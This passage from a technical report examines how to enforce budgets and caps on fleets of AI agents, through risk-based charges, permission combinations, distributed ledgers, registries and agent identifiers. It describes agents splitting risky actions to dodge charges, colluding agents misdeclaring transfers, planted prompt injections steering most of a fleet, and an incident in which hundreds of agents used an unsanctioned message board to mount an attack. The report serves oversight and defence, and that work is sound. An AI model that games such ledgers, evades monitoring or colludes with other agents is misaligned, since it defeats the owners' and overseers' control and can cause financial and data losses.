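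Three of the classes use none of the budget: reading data, adding records, and payments below a set limit. This is convenient for a single agent but leaves a gap when there are many. The system counts a refund split into five as one refund. But if 1,000 agents each issue a small refund to a different customer, every refund is below the limit and none counts against the budget. A deployment-wide ledger would need to count small payments too.

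### Why safe charges can add up to an unsafe total

Value-at-risk, the finance term for a quantile of losses, has a fault long known in finance, which is that the value for two actions together can exceed the sum of their separate values. Suppose two independent actions each have a 4% chance of losing $100 and a 96% chance of losing nothing. Each has a 95% value-at-risk of $0, so the ledger charges nothing for either. But the chance that at least one of them loses money is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the 95% value-at-risk of the pair is $100.

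The gap grows with the fleet. A thousand such actions lose $4,000 on average, but the ledger still shows zero. An agent could also exploit the fault by splitting a risky action in two. A single action with an 8% chance of losing $100 is charged $100, but two actions with a 4% chance each are charged nothing. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* describes the same incentive in business, where value-at-risk can reward a large firm for splitting in two.

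Expected shortfall is the usual alternative. At the 95% level, it is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. For either action alone, the worst 5% consists of the 4% of cases that lose $100 and another 1% that lose nothing, so the average is $80. The ledger would charge $160 for the pair, although the pair's expected shortfall is about $103. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* proves that the expected shortfall of a combination never exceeds the sum of its parts' expected shortfalls, whatever the probability distribution. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, switched from value-at-risk to expected shortfall in its rules on trading losses to capture rare, severe losses.

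Chen keeps quantiles but makes them stricter as the number of actions grows. The owner picks an overall chance of failure, such as 5%, and divides it among all the actions in the period. With two actions, each action's loss may exceed its charge at most 2.5% of the time. If each has a 4% chance of losing $100, that limit is exceeded unless each charge is $100. The chance that any charge proves too low is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5%.

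These safeguards make each order more expensive. The three methods give roughly the following results for a day of 150 orders, using the recovery rates from the purchasing simulation.

| Method | Charge per order | Orders that $250,000 covers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% value-at-risk | 52% of the price | $481,000 |
| 95% expected shortfall | 60% of the price | $420,000 |
| Chen's divided failure chance | 80% of the price | $310,000 |

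The least strict method was good enough for this fleet, because most orders incur some loss and the losses average out over dozens of orders. The stricter methods are worth using when losses are rare and large, as with deleted databases and leaked records. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose value-at-risk because operators know it and simulating it takes little compute, but their ledger would also work with expected shortfall.

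### What happens when the charges are wrong

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested how much accurate charges help and how much errors hurt. On a mixture of refundable and final purchases, a ledger with a separate charge for each type let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value, and 1.7 times as much as the best cap that used the same charge for every type. The advantage over the face-value cap fell to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

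With charges halved, which has the same effect as doubling the budget, 32% of runs overdrew. When charges were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed value got through. Overcharging is easier to correct because people complain when their orders are blocked, whereas a ledger with low charges looks correct until the losses arrive. It is therefore safer to start with high charges and lower them as receipts come in.

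False declarations did more damage. The colluding agents from the previous section could move $459,000 when the ledger charged their transfers correctly. When they falsely declared final transfers as refundable, they moved about $1 million, and 77% of runs overdrew. The runtime therefore has to classify actions itself. But a mistake in a tool's specification would have the same effect for every agent that used the tool.

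The ledger can also fail when every action has the right label. In another test, the event that triggered the buying also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, as could happen if a supplier stopped giving refunds during a shortage. The ledger kept charging 52% for orders that now lost 75% on average, and 59% of runs overdrew the budget.

Raising the charges as soon as the burst began prevented these overdrafts, but only if the runtime detected the burst almost at once. When detection took five time steps of a fifty-step burst, 39% of runs still overdrew. A ten-step delay was no better than no detector. During the alert, the fifty agents propose about 25 orders in ten steps. At the median price, those orders take up nearly $200,000 of a $250,000 budget, so little is left to protect by the time the charges rise.

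Expected shortfall would not solve this unless the estimate included bad days. If someone calculated it from ordinary days, the budget would cover $420,000 of orders, and a 75% loss on all of them would be $315,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest grouping actions that share a likely cause and charging more for each further action in a group, but they have not worked out how steeply the charge should rise.

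Recorded agent behaviour often has shared causes. In 38,452 runs from two public tests of agents, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that an agent's external actions depended mainly on its task and much less on the individual agent. Some runs contained a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in material the agent will read. On average, one planted instruction produced the same external action in 84% of the runs exposed to it, even though the agents had different tasks. These were test environments with planted attacks, so the figure does not measure how often such attacks happen in ordinary use. It does suggest that when one happens, most of the fleet will respond the same way, and charges that assume independent losses will be too low.

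### One budget or several

Some losses have no obvious price in dollars. Suppose a company values each leaked customer record at $150 and counts both leaks and purchases against the same $250,000 budget. On a day when the fleet buys nothing, it could leak 1,666 records and stay within budget. Few owners would accept that, even if $150 were a fair estimate of the damage.

A vector budget gives each kind of use its own limit, so there is no need to convert between them. The ledger applies the same test as before to each component separately, and an action goes ahead only if it passes every test. An agent contract in Ye and Tan's system might allow 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 of external spending, and the run ends when any one of these is used up. They report overall use as the highest percentage used of any component, so an agent that has used 40% of its tokens and 90%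 of its money is at 90%.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) allows a budget to have components for money, paid calls, units of risk, disclosures to a particular recipient, and counts of other actions. Nobody can convert one component into another without separate authorisation. Each component also needs a rule for the most that an action could use, and the checkpoint must be able to enforce that maximum. This makes it easier to limit some harms that are hard to price. For example, the damage from a leaked file has no clear upper limit in dollars, but a checkpoint can count the records in the file and refuse to send more than a set number.

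Separate limits also have drawbacks. The owner has to choose several numbers instead of one, and must be able to bear the fleet reaching every limit on the same day. Unused allowance in one component can't cover a shortage in another. The components can also depend closely on each other. In one *BAGEN* task, an agent managing a warehouse had limits on money, time and storage space, and holding more stock could raise revenue but used up space. Lin and colleagues found that even the best of the five models gave a range for the remaining need that contained the true amount only about half the time.

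*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, instead puts everything on one scale. It gives every tool call an irreversibility score from 0 to 1. A read-only database query scores 0, and sending an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. Each agent keeps a running total, and when the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must pause until a human authorises it to continue. A second budget covers the whole group. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have 5 points each but only 25 between them, so they cannot all use their full allowance.

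The group budget is a true total that a commander can understand without statistics. It also requires a stop for a human decision, which suits a mission with eight drones and few irreversible actions. But the scale ends at 1, so two fully irreversible actions get the same score even if one does a thousand times more harm, and ten actions at 0.1 use as much of the budget as one weapon release. The rule as written also checks the sum only after adding the latest action, so a drone at 4.9 points could take an action worth 1 and finish at 5.9. The purchasing ledger would have blocked that action.

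Sahoo works through the drone mission on paper and reports no tests. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler think a simple sum like this suits sparse, closely supervised operations better than dense fleets, where agents may split actions, misreport them or suffer losses together. But their own ledger is also a sum and has part of the same weakness, since 59% of runs overdrew during the shared shock. Its advantage is that the charges are in dollars of expected damage, which an owner can compare with receipts and correct.

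### Why permissions cannot share the budget

Vector budgets still assume that each action uses something up, but permissions don't run out. Zhu and Wang point out that an agent can copy a permission to two helpers without widening what either may do, yet both may then try to spend the same last dollar. The ledger can be used to decide which helper gets the dollar, but not whether the agents' combined permissions are safe.

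Giving each permission a danger score and capping the sum cannot always block dangerous combinations while allowing harmless ones. Suppose a fleet may hold permissions to open supplier accounts (A), approve payments (P), read customer records (R) and email outsiders (E). A and P together allow fraud, and R and E together allow a leak. The owner considers the pairs A with R and P with E harmless. For a cap C to forbid the dangerous pairs, the scores A + P and R + E must each be greater than C, so the four scores must total more than 2C. For it to allow the harmless pairs, A + R and P + E must each be at most C, so the same four scores can total at most 2C. No set of scores can satisfy both conditions.

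*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general proof that two agents can each pass a safety check and still reach a forbidden outcome together. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) reduces the proof to a single rule, "if p₁ and p₂, then q", where each agent holds one of the two permissions and q is the forbidden outcome.

Spera examined 900 recorded agent runs from public collections and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Most of these steps are presumably harmless, like booking a flight, which in Spera's example needs both a price and a visa check. The 42.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents combine capabilities in dangerous ways.

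A limit on authority therefore has to name combinations of permissions. Spera gives a quick way to check a fleet against them, which starts with every permission the agents hold, adds whatever those permissions jointly make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the result includes a forbidden outcome, the fleet's permissions are unsafe together, even if no agent has yet done anything wrong. The check's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number and size of the rules, so an operator could run it whenever an agent asks for a new permission. It can find only combinations that follow from written rules, and an agent with general tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, may be able to combine permissions in ways nobody has listed.

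## How to keep one budget across separate systems

The purchasing ledger keeps one balance on one machine, and its runtime checks every action against that balance. A large fleet may run in several data centres, each with its own copy of the balance. Suppose the customer has $50,000 of budget left, and agents in Virginia and Ireland each propose an action with a charge of $40,000 at the same moment. Each data centre checks its own copy, which shows $50,000, and approves the action. Each check is correct for its own copy, but together the two approvals overdraw the budget by $30,000.

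The records may then fail to show the overspending. Each data centre enters a new balance of $10,000, and systems commonly reconcile two copies by keeping the most recent value. The merged ledger would then show $10,000 left after $80,000 of charges. Zhu and Wang point out that the copies can agree with each other even when the fleet has spent the same money twice.

In *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) set a counter to 6,000 in a real database spread over three Amazon data centres. They had many programs subtract from it, each checking first that the value was still positive. Together the programs subtracted more than 6,000, and the excess grew with the number of programs.

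### Asking first or dividing in advance

Suppose the connection fails and the software in Ireland cannot reach Virginia. Ireland then cannot determine whether Virginia has spent the last $50,000. Approving a $40,000 charge would overdraw the budget if Virginia has already spent the money, and refusing it would block legitimate work if Virginia has not. Waiting longer doesn't help, because no reply will arrive in either case while the connection is down.

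When the connection between the two sites is broken, Ireland can spend safely only if they agreed beforehand to reserve part of the budget for Ireland. Zhu and Wang prove more generally that if both sides of a broken connection can spend from the same shared money, they risk overdrawing it. An operator who wants a firm cap must therefore either have every site clear its spending through a central ledger first, or divide the budget in advance.

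A central ledger needs very little computing power. In a timing test, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that the bookkeeping for one charge took 2.6 millionths of a second and that each open reservation used 240 bytes of memory. With 32 threads, one machine handled the bookkeeping for a few hundred thousand charges per second. The ledger would need about 24 megabytes of memory for a fleet of 100,000 agents with one open reservation each.

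These figures cover only the bookkeeping on one machine. They leave out the time to save each charge to disk and copy it to a backup, and the time distant sites would wait for an answer. Balegas and colleagues measured round trips of 80 to 163 milliseconds between data centres in the United States and Europe, roughly 30,000 to 60,000 times as long as the bookkeeping.

A central ledger suits large, infrequent payments, because a delay of a tenth of a second is negligible for a purchasing agent that spends minutes choosing a supplier. The delay matters more for agents that make thousands of small calls. The more serious drawback is that a site cannot spend at all if it loses its connection to the ledger.

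### Escrow

The methods for dividing a balance come from database research. In the 1980s, a program that changed a stock level usually locked the record, and other programs that needed it had to wait until the first had finished. O'Neil proposed in *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) that a program set aside only the quantity it might need, as a bank holds money in escrow, and leave the rest available to others.

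The database tracks the lowest and highest levels the stock could end up at, because pending orders might not go through. Suppose a warehouse has 100 units and a customer's order reserves 50. The final level could be anything from 50 to 100, depending on how much of the order goes through. The database would reject a second order for 50 units that must leave at least 20, because the stock could fall to zero. It would accept an order for 20 units that must leave at least 30 instead, because exactly 30 would remain if both orders went through in full. The purchasing ledger applies the same worst-case rule when it counts reserved money as already spent.

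O'Neil also saw a use for escrow when communication is unreliable. A corporation closing a deal on several continents would put the money for that deal in a separate account. If a hurricane or a revolution cut off one of the sites, the corporation could keep using the rest of its funds. O'Neil left open how to apply escrow to a balance that exists in several copies.

### The demarcation protocol

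*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) describes how separate sites can split a limit and adjust their shares over time. In one example, two air bases must keep at least 100 aircraft between them, and each has 80. If each base promises to keep at least 50, either can send away 30 without consulting the other.

The bases can change these promises later if they do it in the right order, and the same is true of sites that share a budget. Suppose Virginia and Ireland may each spend $25,000 of a $50,000 budget, and Ireland needs $10,000 more. Virginia first lowers its own limit to $15,000 and then sends Ireland a message. Ireland raises its limit to $35,000 when the message arrives. Until then, the two limits add up to $40,000. If the message never arrives, $10,000 goes unused, but the sites cannot overdraw. If Ireland raised its limit first, the two limits would briefly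 add up to $60,000.

The protocol also lets a head office cut a budget without stopping work. In another of the paper's examples, a project has a budget of 20 units and has spent nothing. The head office promises not to cut the budget below 10, and the project promises not to spend more than 10, so each can act within its promise without asking the other.

Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina compared their demarcation protocol with two-phase commit, a standard method in which the sites lock the data and agree on each change before making it. In their mathematical model of two sites, the demarcation protocol's throughput was 83% higher for small updates and 25% higher for larger ones. They assumed that no update reached a limit, which is the best case for their protocol.

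### Bounded counters

A bounded counter is a ready-made database component that does this for any number of sites. Balegas and colleagues treat the distance between the counter and its limit as a stock of rights, and each site may use only the rights it holds. A counter that stands at 40 and must not fall below 10 has 30 rights, which three sites could split into 10 each. For a fleet's budget, one right would be one dollar of charges. A site works out what it has left as

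rights left = rights issued here + rights received − rights given away − rights used

A site that starts with all 30 rights, gives 10 to each of two others and uses 5 has 5 left. It can use those 5 without contacting the other sites. Only the site can use or give away its rights, so its record of the rights it has used and given away is always complete. It may not yet have a record of rights that another site has sent, so it can underestimate how many it has left but never overestimate. An error can therefore make it refuse a request that the budget would allow, but cannot make it exceed the budget.

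A site that runs low on rights requests more in the background. It asks a better-supplied site for half the difference between their holdings, and that site never transfers more than half of what it has. When Balegas and colleagues ran a counter down from 6,000, most subtractions were fast, but some were delayed while a site fetched more rights. The delays became more frequent as the counter neared its limit, but the sites never went past it. Under light load, the better of two designs added about 2 milliseconds to each operation.

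Later systems have adopted the idea. The Antidote database includes a bounded counter, which *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) illustrates with a health system's budget. *Stingray* (2025) uses a bounded counter for account balances on a blockchain, so payments don't have to wait for the whole network to agree on their order.

### A worked example with five sites

Suppose the purchasing company divides its daily budget of $250,000 equally among five data centres. By noon, a price alert has come in for the product lines that site A handles, while the other sites have had little activity.

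| Site | Share | Charges so far | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| B | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| D | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| E | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |

An agent at site A now proposes a $30,000 order, which carries a charge of $15,600. If the network is working, site A requests $22,500 from site E, which is half the difference between their remaining budgets. The order then goes through, and site A has $6,900 left.

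If the company chose to give each site its own share of the budget, site A must refuse the order when the network has failed, even though the company still has $150,000, or 60% of its budget. The other sites can keep spending their shares.

| Design | During the failure | Most the fleet can charge that day |
|---|---|---|
| Central ledger at site E | Only site E can spend | $250,000 |
| Divided budget | Sites B to E spend their own shares | $250,000 |
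| Each site trusts its own copy of the balance | All five sites can spend | $850,000 |

The last figure arises because all five sites show the same $150,000 left. If each site spends that amount, they add $750,000 to the $100,000 already charged, and the total is 3.4 times the budget.

A divided budget maintains the cap and lets more of the work continue than a central ledger does, but site A may have no money until the failure ends. Zhu and Wang accept that such a site might refuse requests forever. A daily budget reduces this problem if the company has agreed each site's daily share in advance, because site A could start on a new $50,000 the next morning while still cut off. The company could also give site A a larger share if it knew where demand would arise, but a price alert is hard to predict.

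Dividing the budget among as few sites as possible helps, because smaller shares run out sooner and may not cover even one large order. All the agents in one data centre can use the same local ledger, so the company needs five shares rather than one for each agent.

A transfer that fails partway is harder to handle. If site E sends the $22,500 and gets no reply, it cannot safely reclaim the money after an hour, because site A may have received and spent it. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, neither site may spend the money until a shared record shows that site A accepted the transfer or that site E cancelled it. Losing a whole site raises a similar problem. Balegas and colleagues note that an operator can reissue the rights a lost data centre held, because the other sites' records list them. But the operator has to know that the site has stopped for good and how much it spent after its last update.

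### When an approximate total is good enough

Some resources do not need an exact cap. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes a company that wants to limit a service to 100 megabits per second across ten sites. The total could reach 1,000 if every site allows the full 100, but with a limit of 10 per site, a busy site has to turn traffic away while others have spare capacity.

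Their solution is for each site to measure its own traffic several times a second and send the figure to a few other sites chosen at random, which pass it on. Each site then estimates total demand and discards a matching share of its own traffic:

share discarded = (total demand − limit) ÷ total demand

If demand is 125 and the limit is 100, every site discards 20%. Another version gives each site its own limit, roughly proportional to the number of connections competing for capacity there.

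In a test with two sites, both versions kept traffic to the limit when averaged over a second. Over tenths of a second, the version that discards traffic at random let it through in bursts, while the one with local limits behaved much like a single limiter. The local-limit version also worked well with 490 limiters. But no version can be both perfectly accurate and quick to respond, because a change at one site takes time to reach the others.

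The likely overshoot is the extra rate of use multiplied by the time it takes for news of that use to spread. Suppose five sites each start using an extra million tokens a second, and the news takes half a second to spread. They overshoot by 2.5 million tokens, which would cost $25 at $10 per million, and they can make up for it by using less in the next second. In the same half-second, fifty purchasing agents could each place a $50,000 order, committing $2.5 million in total, and buying less the next day would not cancel those orders.

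An approximate limit is therefore fine for bandwidth, processor time and tokens, where a brief excess does little harm. It works poorly for payments, deletions and disclosures of private data, where most of the damage could happen before the sites exchange any messages.

### Hard and advisory budgets

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler similarly distinguish hard budgets from advisory ones. A hard budget blocks any charge that might exceed the cap, so a site must coordinate with others before exceeding its own share. An advisory budget lets the action proceed and reconciles the accounts later, so the owner can find out that the fleet has exceeded the cap, but the budget cannot prevent this. They recommend that a runtime keep the two kinds separate and report how much work the hard budgets block when sites cannot reach one another. Their tests did not cover such failures.

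Reconciling later works if the action can still be reversed. If Virginia and Ireland each approved a $40,000 draft order, the company can cancel one at no cost, but if both were final payments, it can only spend less the next day. During a network failure, an operator could therefore let a site that has used up its share keep placing draft orders under an advisory budget, while a hard budget still blocks final payments.

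Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also suggest dividing the ledgers by ownership. If all of a workflow's agents run in one data centre, the ledgers for those agents and that workflow can stay there. Then only the customer's total has to span several sites.

### Sites that belong to different organisations

These methods rely on every site to follow the rules. Balegas and colleagues allow for data centres that crash or lose contact, but not for ones that falsify their records. Zhu and Wang allow for malicious agents, but assume the systems that hold the budget and carry out the actions are honest. Assuming honesty is reasonable when one company runs all five sites, but if five companies share the budget, each has a reason to understate its spending.

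Suppose company A spends $80,000 from its $50,000 share but records only $50,000. If the other four companies use their full shares, the ledgers add up to $250,000, while the true total is $280,000. The arithmetic of a bounded counter cannot reveal the overspending because it relies on each company's own record of its spending. Other kinds of cheating can be detected from the records. If company E promises the same $22,500 to both A and B, they can find the duplicate by comparing records, though they may already have spent the money.

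A company can also weaken the scheme without lying, because Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina allow a site to ignore a request for part of its share. Sites within one company would rarely do this, but a separate company may want to keep budget it could need later. More money would then go unused while other companies' agents had to stop.

Detecting false reports requires evidence that the reporting company does not control. An auditor could compare each ledger with bank statements and suppliers' invoices. The comparison would uncover the missing $30,000 only after company A had spent it, so the shared cap would work like an advisory budget backed by the threat of a penalty.

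Tamper-resistant metering would put the check where company A cannot alter it. In Zhu and Wang's design, a gateway carries out an action only if it comes with a signed permit tied to that action and to money already set aside for it. If company A's bank ran the gateway and an independent body issued the shares, company A could not exceed its share by keeping false books. It could still pay from an account at another bank that did not require permits.

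## Registries of running agents

To count an action against the right budget, a ledger needs a reliable record of whose agent is acting. Inside one company, the runtime has that record because it started the agent. But a bank that receives a payment order from an agent it has never dealt with needs an outside source for the record. A registry of running agents would provide one by listing which agents are active, which model each runs on and whom each acts for.

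### What an entry has to record

A registry that supports a cap needs at least five fields.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model M, November release | Counts the agent towards that model's total |
| Responsible party | A purchasing company | Identifies the budget that pays and who answers for the agent |
| Permissions | Orders of up to $50,000 | Allows a check for dangerous combinations across the fleet |
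| Parent agent | The agent that planned the purchases | Charges a sub-agent's actions to the right budget |
| Start and end | 09:14:05 to 09:14:35 | Gives the number of agents running at any moment |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data, complicates the first field. If the registry treats a fine-tuned variant as a new model, the variant starts with a full, unused cap, and a customer could get another by fine-tuning again. Under the scheme in *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), the variant would have its own identifier, linked to the original's. A ledger could use that link to count both against one cap.

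An agent's end time is harder to collect than its start time because a crashed agent cannot report that it has stopped. The registry could expire each entry unless the runtime keeps renewing it, much as the Cycles ledger expires old reservations.

Directories of AI products and lists of approved agents don't have these fields. Suppose a bank runs 400 invoice agents, all built on one product. The product has one entry in a directory and one in a list of approved agents, while a registry of running agents would have 400. If the bank starts another 1,000 agents, the registry grows to 1,400 entries and the other two don't change. Directories and approved lists can help a customer choose an agent, but nobody can add up a total from them.

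### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to find out where agents are working and for whom. An agent identifier is a label attached to what the agent sends out, such as a line at the top of a payment request. Real-time monitoring automatically checks the agent's behaviour as it acts. Activity logs record the agent's inputs and outputs, which investigators can read later.

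The identifier shows which account's cap an agent's usage counts against. Monitoring can stop an agent before it does damage, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest it could flag breaches of usage caps, heavy use of compute, large payments and large numbers of sub-agents. They also propose combining data from many agents to catch behaviour that is harmful only when vast numbers of them do it at once. The agents could then be paused until a human confirms the activity, as a bank suspends a card.

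Logs are mostly useful after an incident. In the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 carried out the attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) attributes these figures to a follow-up investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. A registry would have shown how many agents were running at any moment, but not that they were exchanging messages.

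No single party sees everything a registry would need. The company that serves the model can see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, though it may have promised customers not to keep them. A bank or an online shop sees only the requests that reach it, but those come from agents running on every developer's models. The company serving the model is therefore better placed to count agents, while the bank is better placed to count payments.

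Chan, Kolt and colleagues worked out the identifier in more detail. Each ID has one part for the AI system and another for the particular instance, and includes or links to further information. They suggest starting this information with a description of the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or that it created.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues illustrate the value of those links with an agent that makes scam phone calls through many sub-agents, some of them running on other companies' models. The telephone company records the ID behind each call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. The researchers concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so in this case the IDs might only save time. The links matter more for a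 ledger, because the budget to charge must be identified before the call goes through.

IDs also have to resist forgery. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to their own agent. Under a cap, attaching someone else's ID would count the attacker's resource use against that person's or company's limit. Encrypted connections protect against altered IDs, and digital signatures protect against invented ones. Existing standards can tie an ID to a particular output so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere.

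An agent's behaviour can't prove its identity. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of current standards, points out that the same prompt may lead to quite different actions each time. It describes a more dependable check that companies use for ordinary software. A small program on each machine examines the process requesting a credential, including which software image it came from and which account it runs under, and issues the credential only if these match the records. A rogue process on the same machine therefore can't get another's identity just by requesting it.

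Some instances will go unregistered even on a developer's own servers. A customer can combine the answers of two instances in a third system that runs on the customer's computer, and the developer would see two unrelated conversations. A user can also copy the text of an old conversation into a new one by hand, which breaks the link between them. The developer could search for similar inputs from the same user, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues think this is intrusive and may suit only high-stakes uses.

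Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter rule for their supervised market, tying every agent to a verified legal owner. Each agent would need an unforgeable cryptographic identifier listed in a central directory. The rule would also cover agents created by other agents, so a chain of sub-agents of any length would still lead back to a person or company. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use services, though perhaps at a slower rate.

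A cap needs something closer to the strict rule, because spending by unregistered agents would not count towards the total. But the rule need not apply to every agent. A cap on payments requires IDs only from agents that can pay, and a bank can enforce this by refusing payment orders without one. Chan, Ezell and colleagues see banks and other services as a way to reach agents that people run on their own hardware, where no developer can monitor them. However, an agent can avoid the ID check by using an ordinary web page and passing for a human customer.

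### How to count agents that last thirty seconds

Suppose an agent has to compare 200 suppliers. It could start 200 sub-agents that each work for 30 seconds, or do the comparisons itself, one after another, in 100 minutes. The usual measures give these results if we don't count the parent agent in the first case.

| Measure | 200 sub-agents for 30 seconds each | One agent for 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
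| Agents started | 200 | 1 |
| Most running at once | 200 | 1 |
| Agent-hours | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Legal owners | 1 | 1 |

A cap on the number of agents would treat a single agent and 200 sub-agents very differently, even when they do the same work. It would push customers towards fewer agents that each run for longer and hold more permissions, which would be little improvement. An allowance for each agent would push customers towards more agents, because 200 sub-agents would get 200 times the single agent's allowance.

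The number of agents also depends on what counts as one. Chan, Kolt and colleagues define an instance by its user and its history, so a user who asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer five times adds five instances to the total without doing anything of consequence.

Agent-hours avoid this problem and track compute use fairly well, but like compute, they are a poor guide to external actions. An agent that waits all night for a supplier's reply accumulates hours without doing anything. The number of legal owners is the most stable of these measures, but one owner may have a single agent or 100,000.

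The number of running agents is therefore a poor cap. It would be better to give each owner a budget for money, compute or external actions, and to use the registry to look up whose budget an agent should draw on. The 200 sub-agents together would then have the same allowance as the single agent. The count would still be a useful warning sign, because a sudden jump could mean that a fault is making agents copy themselves.

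Even this requires a record of every sub-agent. If 1,000 customers each run the supplier comparison once a minute, they start 200,000 sub-agents a minute, or about 3,300 a second. The average number running at any moment is the rate at which they start multiplied by how long they last:

3,333 per second × 30 seconds ≈ 100,000

The registry would have only 100,000 live entries at a time but would record 288 million agents in a day, so periodic reports would miss most of this activity. If a company ran the comparison once a day with all the sub-agents running at the same time, a snapshot taken at a random moment would have a 1 in 2,880 chance of including them.

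*Beyond the Sum* (2025), a paper on the infrastructure that markets for agents would need, anticipates that agents may start and stop thousands of times a second. It warns that the bodies that issue digital certificates would become a bottleneck because they work at a pace suited to people and companies. The slow step is checking who is behind each new agent. Recording 3,300 entries a second is feasible, since the bookkeeping for the purchasing ledger ran much faster than that on one machine.

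One solution is for the central registry to verify each company once, so that it would need to handle 1,000 companies instead of 288 million agents. The company's runtime then gives each sub-agent a short-lived credential, with signatures that trace back to the parent and the company. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification, defines delegation chains of this kind and has rules for binding an agent to a human sponsor.

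The drawback is that the central registry relies on companies to report their own counts. A company may be tempted to report 20 sub-agents instead of 200, just as the site in the previous section understated its spending. Underreporting agents matters less if the budget belongs to the owner, since every payment has to come from the owner's account however many agents are involved.

### One party with many identities

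A budget for each owner works only if an owner cannot register twice. Suppose a registry admits anyone who signs up and gives each registrant a budget of $100 a day. An owner who signs up 1,000 times can spend $100,000 a day, and every entry looks correct.

Douceur named this the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He proved that a network without a trusted authority cannot rule the attack out under realistic conditions. Members who know one another only through messages might try to expose false identities by giving each one a puzzle that takes computing power to solve. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest member's computer, so a party with 1,000 times as much computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles at once and pass for 1,000 members. If the tests take place at different times, one ordinary computer can pass for any number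 of members by solving their puzzles one after another.

Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem. If the network admits anyone whom ten members vouch for, an attacker who gets ten false identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

An authority can prevent this by tying each identity to something that is hard to multiply. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes using security hardware. Many computers contain a chip with a secret key that the manufacturer put there and nobody can copy out. A registrar checks the chip, and no chip may support a second identity in the same registry, even after the first has been retired. A thousand identities would therefore require a thousand devices. The proposal is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and has not been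 adopted as a standard.

Drake argues that the cost of the devices makes large-scale fraud unprofitable, but whether it does depends on how much an identity is worth. If a USB security key costs $30, a thousand keys cost $30,000. If each identity has an allowance of $100 a day, those keys would allow $100,000 of spending on the first day.

Hardware also identifies machines better than it identifies agents. One server can run thousands of instances, and none of the 200 sub-agents in the supplier comparison would have its own chip. They could share the server's identity, which is acceptable if the budget belongs to the server's owner. Otherwise they would fall into one of the draft's weaker tiers. A virtual chip offers no protection against the cloud company that creates it, and the draft relies on reputation and rate limits on registration for agents with only a software key. Drake kept both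 tiers in an October 2026 revision.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone register an agent by calling a function that requires no information. A description can be added later. Whoever holds the agent's token owns the agent and can transfer it. Clients rate agents from 0 to 100, and other people can use the ratings to decide which agents to trust. According to the specification, Sybil attacks remain possible, because one party can create both the agents and the clients who praise them. Others would have to build services for judging which reviewers are reliable.

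| | Drake's draft | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on identities | One per device, except in the weaker tiers | None |
| Responsible party | Contact address for a human operator, optional | Holder of the token |
| Can the identity change hands? | No | Yes |
| Model and parent agent | Not among the standard fields | Not among the standard fields |

Neither would support a deployment-wide cap as it stands. Both are meant to let strangers recognise an agent and look up its reputation, so someone who creates a false identity with no reputation gains little. Under a cap, however, a new identity is valuable immediately if it comes with an unused budget. A registry could give new identities a budget of zero until someone verifies the owner, but this would bring back the verifying authority that ERC-8004 is designed to avoid.

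Legal identity lets a court make the owner pay for losses. But companies are easy to set up, and a person with fifty of them could obtain fifty budgets. The authority would have to look for the people behind each company, as banks do when they check customers' identities.

### What the law requires

Two bills before the US Congress deal with registering or listing agents. Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced it on July 21. It concerns agents that shop, post or manage accounts for consumers on large online platforms. Warner's announcement describes a registry of "trusted AI agents" at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

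The June draft, published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner, would require whoever operates or offers agents to register, including people who run an agent only for themselves. A company would register before its first agent used a platform's official interface, and could then run any number of agents. The FTC could accept the company's own statement that it meets the terms, with an evaluation to follow within 180 days. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same registration of providers in the bill as introduced, which is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

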